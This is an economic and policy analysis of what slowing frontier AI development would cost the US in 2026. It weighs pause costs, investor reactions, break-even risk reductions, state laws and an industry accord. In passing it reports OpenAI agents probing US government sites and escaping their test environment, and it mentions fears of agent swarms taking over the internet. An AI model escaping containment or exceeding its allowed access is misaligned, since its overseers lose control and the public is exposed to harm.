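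Nearly all of those 25 days fell in the third quarter of 2026, when US GDP grew at a 4.3% rate. A leading lab can evidently stop training for a few weeks without visible harm to the economy. This is weak evidence about the effects of a long halt, because suppliers had no reason to think OpenAI would stop buying compute. However, the company has told them to expect more interruptions, saying in a statement that it would probably have to "hit pause" again (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

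#### Revenue that arrives later

Delaying a model also delays its revenue. At its latest growth rate, Anthropic would take in about $25 billion in the fourth quarter. If the whole growth path slipped by six weeks, revenue in that quarter would be about $21 billion, or $4 billion less. This is close to a worst case, because Anthropic would keep gaining customers with its existing models, and the delayed model would not have been ready for sale that soon even without the delay.

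Some of the $4 billion would go to rivals, which is a loss to Anthropic's shareholders but not to the economy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Parekh reports that Amodei puts American labs rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a lead.

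Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so shareholders did not treat the six-week delay as the start of a bust. Investors may have thought that the delay would save money, or that stricter rules would protect the leading labs. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) argues similarly that a coordinated pause would let the labs recoup their spending while expensive safety standards kept out smaller competitors. The rise could also be partly a rebound, because the shares had been below their initial price of $83 a week before.

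### From a pause to a bust

Idle chips are a small expense for a $32.5 trillion economy. Even leaving Anthropic's research compute idle for a year would waste less than $20 billion at early-2026 spending rates, or 0.06% of GDP. The larger danger is that investors cut their estimates of what AI will eventually earn.

The share-price formula used earlier, with a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5%, shows roughly how much the expected length of a slowdown matters. The table applies it to the Magnificent Seven technology companies, assuming that other shares hold steady and that the wealth effect is 1 to 3 cents per dollar.

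| What investors expect | Fall in the seven companies' shares | Household wealth lost | Cut in yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stops for one year, then resumes | 5% | $1.2tn | $12–37bn (up to 0.1% of GDP) |
| Growth stops for three years, then resumes | 13% | $3.2tn | $32–96bn (0.1–0.3%) |
| Growth is one point lower for ever | 25% | $6.2tn | $62–185bn (0.2–0.6%) |

These loss estimates are probably too high, because not all of the companies' growth comes from AI. But a pause with no set end date could cause the damage shown in the last row even if it lasted only a year.

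#### A sudden ban or a phased limit

If a law immediately ended the construction of AI data centres, US output would fall by 0.9% of GDP over two years, based on the earlier example of a complete halt, before any multiplier or fall in share prices. If the government instead reduced construction by a fifth of its initial level each year for five years, the loss would be about 0.18% of GDP a year. Assuming, as before, that each percentage point of interest-rate cuts eventually adds half a percent to GDP, the Federal Reserve could offset that loss with cuts of less than 0.4 points a year. The slower pace could also let electricians finish their current sites and give utilities time to look for other customers.

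A milder limit that held AI investment at its present share of GDP would reduce annual growth by around half a percentage point but would not eliminate any construction jobs at first.

Phasing in a limit does little to protect share prices, because investors react to the announcement at once, even if the limit takes effect years later. The delay also gives labs a reason to hurry. Importers rushed to buy before the tariffs of 2025. Similarly, a lab that knew a training limit would start in January might begin its largest and riskiest run in December. A sensible law would phase in limits on construction but apply limits on the most dangerous training quickly.

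Lenders can allow for a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days when they set the terms of a loan. A regulator's power to block a training run is harder to price, because lenders don't know in advance when a refusal will come or how long it will last. Clear tests, published well before a lab starts training, would reduce that uncertainty.

#### Whether existing models could fill the data centres

A ban on training would free the four fifths of Anthropic's compute that goes to research, so customers' use would have to grow fivefold to fill the company's capacity. At the company's latest growth rate of 47% a quarter, that would take just over a year. If growth fell to 15% a quarter because there were no new models to sell, it would take nearly three years, about half the life of the servers.

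Demand for existing models could plausibly keep today's data centres in use, although at lower rents for a while. It is much less likely to justify the new ones companies plan to build, since the two leading labs' revenue is only about a tenth of what equipment bought at the 2026 rate must eventually earn. A training ban that lasted for years would probably lead hyperscalers to cut their orders even if the law did not limit construction.

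### How much risk a slowdown would have to remove

A slowdown pays for itself if:

reduction in risk × value at stake > cost of the slowdown

Economists estimate the money value of a life from the extra pay people accept for small risks of death. If 100,000 workers each want an extra $100 a year to take a job with a one in 100,000 chance of death, together they are paid an extra $10 million for one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, and US government departments use somewhat higher figures.

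At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Suppose a slowdown went badly and cost 1.5% of GDP, or $490 billion, as in the IMF's scenario for a bust. It would break even if it reduced the chance of everyone's death by:

$490 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.014 percentage points

This is about one chance in 7,000. The same division gives the break-even point for other costs.

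| Outcome of the slowdown | Cost | Risk reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| One lab loses six weeks of growth | $4bn | 1 in 850,000 |
| AI investment pulls back mildly, 0.3% of GDP | $98bn | 1 in 35,000 |
| A bust on the IMF's scale, 1.5% of GDP | $490bn | 1 in 7,000 |
| A bust on Fitch's scale, 2.8% of GDP | $910bn | 1 in 3,700 |
| A 1.5% loss in each of five years | $2.4tn | 1 in 1,400 |

The calculation ignores people in other countries and future generations, and counting either group would lower the threshold. It also depends on the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from small risks to individuals. Nobody knows whether people would value a small risk of extinction in the same way.

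By this test, a slowdown is harder to justify if the disaster it might prevent is smaller. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $300 billion, a slowdown that cost $490 billion would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent the disaster. A delay that cost $4 billion would be worthwhile if it made the disaster about 1.3 percentage points less likely.

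#### Jones's estimate

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone or nearly everyone. He began with the pandemic in 2020, when the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through lower economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

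He then makes a calculation similar to the break-even one. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years and the spending would remove the risk, that sum would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year.

Safety spending might remove only part of the risk from AI, so Jones built a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety. Each extra dollar spent on safety lowers the risk by less than the one before. People should stop when the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly a dollar. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is a reduction of one in ten million in a person's chance of dying. In most of the cases he considered, the best amount was at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people cared nothing for future generations.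 One percent of US GDP is now about $325 billion. If safety spending has little effect, however, the best amount can be zero.

Jones's result does not favour a slowdown over other ways of reducing the risk. A government could spend 1% of GDP on safety research, security and testing while labs kept training new models. To be justified, a slowdown has to reduce the risk by more per dollar than these alternatives, or make them more effective by giving researchers time. Amodei makes the second argument. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

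### Objections to the calculation

A threshold of one in 7,000 is so low that supporters of almost any policy meant to prevent extinction could claim it passes. Nobody can measure a change of 0.014 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened. The test can show that a slowdown is not obviously too expensive, but it cannot show that a given slowdown works. For example, a six-week delay would not reduce the risk if it ended with the same model and safeguards.

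People also disagree widely about the size of the risk. Cappelletti quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current course, while Condon reports that President Trump considers the fears overblown. Someone who puts the total risk below one in 7,000 should reject a slowdown that costs 1.5% of GDP, even if it would eliminate the danger. But someone who puts the risk at several percent could justify the same slowdown with only modest confidence that the extra time would help.

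#### Rivals who do not stop

If American labs slow down and Chinese ones continue, the total risk of a catastrophe could rise. Suppose a slowdown cuts the chance of a catastrophe caused by an American lab from 5% to 4%, but raises the chance of one caused by a less careful rival from 2% to 3.5%. The total would rise by half a percentage point, and the country would also bear the economic cost of the slowdown. Amodei himself argued earlier in 2026 that authoritarian countries would keep going.

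How quickly a rival could catch up depends on the limit. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a lab builds two much stronger models a year and is delayed 20 to 60 days each time, it loses 40 to 120 days a year. The lead would then last between one and a half and nine years, assuming that Chinese labs kept up their present pace. Their pace might slow, because some of their progress comes from studying American models, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China alongside any slowdown. American labs could therefore wait two or three months and still keep their lead for some time, but they would lose it in an open-ended pause unless China agreed to pause too.

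#### Lives lost to delay

Better AI might save lives, so delaying it could cause more deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. About 3 million Americans die each year. If future AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths and a slowdown delayed this by a year, 300,000 more people would die. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $3 trillion, six times the assumed loss of GDP. The slowdown would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points to break even.

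On these assumptions, lost medical progress is by far the largest cost of a slowdown. But the assumptions are favorable to AI. New drugs have to pass clinical trials that take years, and labs can use existing models to look for treatments while they wait to train the next one, so a year's delay in frontier AI would probably delay most cures by less than a year. Many of the people saved would also be old, and some economists give less weight to a death that takes away 5 years of life than to one that takes away 50.

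In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones found that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction for AI that lengthens their lives than for AI that only makes them richer. Extra income matters less to people already well off, but extra years of life keep their value. The case against a slowdown is therefore stronger when it rests on AI's medical benefits than when it rests on GDP.

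#### The cost of waiting

A slowdown may cost more the longer a government delays it. Goldman Sachs expects US AI investment to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. If half of that investment still goes on imports, a complete halt would remove about 1.4% of GDP in 2028, compared with 0.9% in 2026. By 2028, companies will also have borrowed more, signed longer contracts and hired more electricians, and households may own more AI shares.

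Delaying a slowdown has some advantages. By 2028 more data centres may have paying customers, which would make a training limit easier to bear, and evaluators will know more about which models are dangerous. The boom could also end by itself, leaving less investment to lose. But delay could also make a halt more expensive. If its total cost grew in line with AI investment, from 1.5% to 2.3% of GDP, the risk reduction needed to justify it would rise only from 0.014 to 0.022 percentage points. The larger effect would be on political opposition, because more companies, workers and shareholders would have something to lose.

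## How policymakers have weighed growth against safety

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued against slowing AI investment because the economy depended on it. He wrote on X that a reversal in that investment would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable. He cited a Wall Street Journal report as evidence. The investment site Longport correctly gives AI's share as nearly half of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, while the Asianet article mistakenly gives it as nearly half of GDP itself.

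By May 2026 Sacks had left the post and was making a larger claim, writing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and putting AI's share of first-quarter growth at 75% (Bove, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). Official data give roughly that share if one counts all information-processing equipment, software, and research and development, which together contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth. But that total includes drug research and does not subtract imports. Federal Reserve staff subtracted some imports and found a contribution of 0.73 points for the same quarter, about a third of growth. Even on Sacks's figure, the economy would still have grown by about 0.5% without AI's contribution.

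Sacks had also shifted from talking about a reversal in investment to talking about a stop in progress. His later claim also assumes that investors would stop building once progress stopped. They might during a ban lasting years, but they did not when OpenAI halted training for 25 days in 2026.

### The campaign against state AI laws

In November 2025, Trump wrote that investment in AI was making the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, but that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine" (quoted in Raw Story's *Trump melts down over 'Black George Washington' in bizarre rant*). He wanted one federal standard in place of 50 sets of state rules. Congress had already rejected a similar proposal that July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

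When Trump announced an executive order in December, his main argument was about foreign rivals. He said the US needed "only One Rulebook" to keep its lead and that rules from 50 states would destroy AI "in its infancy", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Claims States Are 'Killing AI'*. At the signing, Sacks promised to leave child-safety laws alone and push back only on "the most onerous" state rules, Atlanta Black Star (2025) reported. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order. Trump's order instead directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

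Some Republicans objected to the override for reasons unrelated to growth. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis's complaint was about who should govern. He called the override a "subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from protecting children, intellectual property, and their own power and water supplies, according to Fox News.

The administration does not seem to have estimated what state laws cost. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks worried that America could lose the AI race "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states", Fortune (2026) reported. That number probably counts bills, most of which never pass, and the number of laws is a poor measure of their cost. California's law on the most capable models took effect that month, and hyperscaler capex rose by 87% in 2026. This is only weak evidence that state rules are harmless, since California's rules are narrow, but such growth would be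 surprising if state rules were severely restricting investment.

### Data centres and the Golden Goose

On 31 August 2026, Trump made his most direct economic appeal to voters who opposed data centres near them. He wrote that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and that "if we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame" (Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*). He promised jobs and far lower taxes, and said China was delighted with the opposition. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) notes that the midterm elections were nine weeks away and that Republicans had been trying to avoid the subject.

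The promised jobs are mostly in construction. Bove cites researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, who found that the local benefits of a large data centre decline substantially once it is built. The promised tax revenue does arrive in some places, such as Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres and gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. But many states exempt servers from sales tax to attract data centres, so lost state revenue can offset part of a county's gain.

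Two weeks later, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower development, Trump again warned Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*). His warning conflated local opposition to data centres with calls to slow AI development for safety. A town that rejects a data centre pushes it somewhere else, as Trump himself had pointed out in August, whereas a national limit on training restricts what labs may do inside data centres without moving them. Roytburg cites an Annenberg poll in which 61% of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. Their reasons may have little to do with a catastrophe caused by AI, so the poll does not measure support for a safety slowdown.

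### China and national security

When reporters asked Trump about slowing the AI labs, he talked mostly about China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he cancelled the signing of an AI safety order in May 2026 because he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". In July, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, he said "We're looking at controls", but not ones that would put America second to China (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). In September he said "we can put guardrails", then complained of "negative forces" "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

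The administration did act when officials saw a threat to national security. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This alarmed officials enough to reverse course, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order that lets companies choose whether the government reviews their models before release. In *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding called the order his second administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance to date.

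Later that month the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for about two weeks, fearing that users could get around their safeguards. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), it relied on export-control law because the US has no AI-specific safety law. Anthropic's total revenue at the time was about $1.8 billion every two weeks, and the banned models earned only part of that. The administration was therefore willing to impose a short slowdown on a leading lab, at a cost too small to matter to the economy. The administration's supporters disagreed about such limits. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported Sacks' warning that restricting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the global race.

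The arguments need separating because different evidence would answer each of them.

| Argument against slowing AI | Who made it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth would collapse | Sacks, November 2025 and May 2026 | Evidence that a limit leaves most investment in place |
| China would take the lead | Trump, May to September 2026 | A limit that China also accepts and others can verify |
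| Towns would lose jobs and tax revenue | Trump, August 2026 | Proof that sites bring few permanent jobs or large tax breaks |
| Fifty sets of rules are unworkable | Trump, December 2025 | A national law, whether strict or lenient |

An agreement with Beijing would not address Sacks's worry about growth. The US and Chinese governments took a small step in late September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, by agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later, Trump told reporters that he had not wanted to do anything, "because we're leading".

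### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after Amodei's call, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a one-page agreement at the White House. The leaders included Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

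Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. According to its text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

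The accord cost the economy almost nothing. It sets no limit on training, releases or construction, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. This also makes it hard to judge how much the accord improved safety. An auditor who finds a weakness reports to the company's own board, which can decide to go ahead anyway.

A voluntary accord also doesn't change the labs' incentives, since a lab that is alone in delaying a model still loses customers to its rivals. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, told Rugaber and colleagues that only liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of the labs' decisions. Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". *Top AI builders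 are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Congress had passed nothing by then.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks instead attributes labs' requests for rules to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by keeping out competitors. He had accused Amodei of this before and did so again on 13 September, Garekar reports. Sacks wrote that if Anthropic's models were frightening enough to slow down, the company could do so without "anyone else's permission". He thought it also had a selfish reason to be careful, since it could face huge legal claims if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

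When Amodei outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments and outside audits on 30 November, Sacks gave a more specific reason why such rules would protect the leading labs from competition. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, but they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Trump had argued nearly the opposite in September, that the rules would ruin the leading labs. He asked who had ever seen the leaders of an industry call for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

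Sacks is right about the arithmetic. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend half its revenue on it, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, would spend 0.015%. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that regulation could only benefit the large labs, which can pay for the lawyers and safety teams. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in July that the companies with "the most to lose from an AI slowdown" were lobbying hardest for regulation.

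#### How thresholds change the cost

Three states have passed AI safety laws that exempt small developers and do not require permission to train a model. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and the law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

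For a company at the revenue threshold, a $10 million cost would take 2% of revenue, which is a burden but not ruinous. The laws may cost the largest labs too little to change their behavior much. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The laws therefore depend more on publicity and the threat of lawsuits than on fines.

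A threshold based on computing power can reach much smaller companies. Sacks objected on 30 November to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models need, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the training run costs:

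10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $14 million

A small company could spend about $14 million to train a single model with 10²⁵ operations, and compliance costs of $10 million would add about 70% to its bill. The EU already uses that cutoff to identify models that might pose systemic risks. California's cutoff is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, or about $140 million. Sacks is right that the lower cutoff would cover more small developers, but that is an argument about where to set the cutoff, and adding a revenue test would exempt most of them.

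Exempting smaller models also carries safety risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Training also gets cheaper every year, so a model below today's threshold may soon do what a model above it does now.

A lab's self-interest is a reason to examine its proposals closely, but a rule that protects incumbents can also reduce risk. Fortune (2026) notes that many industries have thrived under safety regulation. Airlines are an example, since certification makes aircraft expensive to develop, but few people would fly without it.

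### Congress and foreign governments

Congress has been slower than the states. Garekar found that its leaders agreed in September that something should be done but had no firm plans. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and will face the question of whether a federal law should be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules. Parekh expects a floor. AI companies would then still face differing state laws, the burden that Trump's order was meant to remove.

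Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed the ban on superintelligence with Representative Greg Casar, argued in a June op-ed quoted by Fortune (2026) that everyone should benefit from the trillions AI creates. This responds to people who defend AI by pointing to growth, since households that own few shares have gained little from the boom. It does not answer the objection that a pause could put electricians and waiters out of work before any gains reached them. Neither the bill's sponsors nor Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has also called for a pause, seems to have published an estimate of what one would cost.

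The sponsors' best economic reply would be that the bill allows construction to continue and companies to keep selling less advanced AI. That reply would be stronger if the bill defined superintelligence narrowly enough to exclude models already on sale, while still banning the systems the sponsors fear most.

Leaders abroad have found it easier to support a slowdown. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has backed the idea of pacing. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it, VandeHei and Allen report. Europe has less AI investment to lose than the US, and no lab on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. But a slowdown that turned into a bust would hurt Europe too. In the IMF's April scenario, output in the euro area falls by 1%.

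### Who would rescue the industry

If AI is as important to the economy as Sacks claims, investors may expect the government to rescue the industry. At a Wall Street Journal event in November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" for financing AI chips. She said a guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let the company borrow more against the same equipment.

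She withdrew the remark within hours, saying the word had muddied her point. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories. Sacks replied for the White House that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Less than three weeks later, some readers took his warning about a recession as preparation for a bailout, and he wrote that he was "puzzled that anyone could interpret this post as supporting a bailout".

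The suspicion had some logic, because a promise not to intervene is hard to believe if a general reversal would cause a recession that the country "can't afford". Banks had no written guarantee before 2008 either, but many of their lenders correctly guessed that the government would step in.

Expecting government help encourages companies and their investors to take risks, even if the help never arrives. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion on a data centre that is equally likely to return $18 billion or nothing. The average return is $9 billion, so it should not build. If its investors expect the government to cover half of any loss, the average return they expect rises to $11.5 billion, and building looks worthwhile.

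| | Success | Failure | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, no help expected | +$8bn | −$10bn | −$1bn |
| Investors, half of losses covered | +$8bn | −$5bn | +$1.5bn |
| Taxpayers, half of losses covered | $0 | −$5bn | −$2.5bn |

The data centre still loses $1 billion on average, but now somebody will build it. Lenders would likewise charge a neocloud lower interest if they thought Washington would not let it default.

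A promise never to slow AI also protects investors, though from regulators rather than from losses. On the morning of the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he thinks will be bigger than the industrial revolution. Investors who believe him can ignore the chance that a safety law will leave their data centres idle, so they build more and the economy becomes more dependent on their spending.

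Public ownership of AI labs could make a government rescue more likely. Sacks attacked Sanders's June proposal as nationalisation, but hours later Trump "effectively endorsed the premise", according to Fortune. The magazine cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies. As a shareholder, the government would receive part of the labs' profits, as Sanders wants. But it would also lose money on its shares whenever it blocked a training run, and it would have another reason to prop up a failing lab.

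### What official bodies have studied

The IMF, the BIS and the Federal Reserve have all examined the financial risks of AI. Their work covers debt and the falls in share prices and output that would follow if AI disappointed investors. No government, central bank or international organisation appears to have published a cost-benefit study of slowing AI development for safety. The closest work is by academic economists such as Charles Jones, who estimated how much a society should spend to reduce the risk from AI, but not the cost of any particular policy.

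The administration has been able to argue that a slowdown would cost too much without publishing an estimate of the cost, partly because US procedures don't require one. Agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of a major regulation before they issue it, but this requirement doesn't apply to a voluntary accord or a decision to do nothing. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's effect on the federal budget, not its value to society.

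An official study could estimate the cost of a delay, though it could not measure the safety benefit. Economists at the IMF or the Federal Reserve could use their models to compare the costs of a 90-day wait, a limit on new data centres and a ban on training, as they already do for different busts. Legislators would then know which proposals cost so little that even a small safety benefit would justify them.

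The IMF has linked safety to growth by counting an escaped AI program and an AI-driven cyberattack among the possible causes of a bust. A safety failure that caused a bust would also be an economic failure, so some of the money lost to a slowdown would buy protection against a crash.

### Is AI too big to pause?

Sacks in effect argued that the government should not slow AI, because AI investment supplies much of US growth and a slowdown would cause a recession.

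He overstates the economy's dependence on AI investment, but the dependence is real. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that capital spending by AI firms, together with the consumer spending that rising AI shares encourage, adds over a percentage point to growth, though it leaves open how much of the equipment is imported. If both levelled off, an economy growing at 2.3% would slow to a little over 1%, and it would slow further only if they fell. Bivens calculates that a $10 trillion loss in the stock market would cut consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He thinks this would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession, but warns that the economy might not be otherwise healthy.

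Sacks's argument that a slowdown would lead to a recession also assumes that every slowdown is a halt. It is a reasonable objection to an open-ended ban on training, but a weak one to a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Even where the danger of recession is real, it does not follow that the government should leave AI alone. A more dependent economy loses more in a deliberate slowdown, but it also loses more in a bust that nobody chose. Leaving aside any catastrophe it might prevent, a limit on AI has this effect on expected output:

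gain = (reduction in the chance of a bust × loss in a bust) − cost of the limit

Suppose the limit costs 0.3% of GDP and a bust costs 1.5%. The limit breaks even if it makes a bust 20 percentage points less likely, because 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.3. If the economy becomes twice as dependent on AI, both costs double, to 0.6% and 3%, but the break-even reduction is still 20 percentage points.

Few limits would achieve a reduction as large as twenty points. A badly designed limit could frighten investors and make a bust more likely, in which case the economy's dependence on AI investment would be a reason against it. The economic benefits of most slowdowns would probably not cover their economic costs, so the case for them has to rest on the catastrophes they might prevent, and that benefit does not shrink as companies build more data centres.

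After the financial crisis, governments drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the economy's dependence on large banks. Some banks had become too big to fail, and few people argued that their importance to the economy was a reason to leave them unsupervised. Regulators made the largest ones hold extra capital and submit to stricter supervision.

Dependence on AI investment is also a reason to make rules early. A company that learns of a training limit before it commits $44 billion to a one-gigawatt site can build a smaller one or design it for serving customers, but once it has committed the money, it can only take the loss. However, legislators who act early may know little about the danger and restrict the wrong things, which is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Congress could reduce that problem by publishing now the tests a model must pass and applying them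 only when models become capable enough to matter.

Stronger financial buffers have the widest appeal because they would help in both a bust and a safety slowdown, and people can support them whatever they think about the risk from AI. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the boom, so each extra percentage point of capital against it would be about $10 billion, less than 2% of what Goldman expects the US to spend on AI investment in 2026. Regulators could also require companies to disclose their leases and guarantees in a standard format, which would help lenders tell a sound neocloud from a weak one in a panic. Banks and borrowers would complain that such rules make financing more expensive and slow construction a little. But officials who believe the country could not withstand a reversal have more reason than most to accept these drawbacks.
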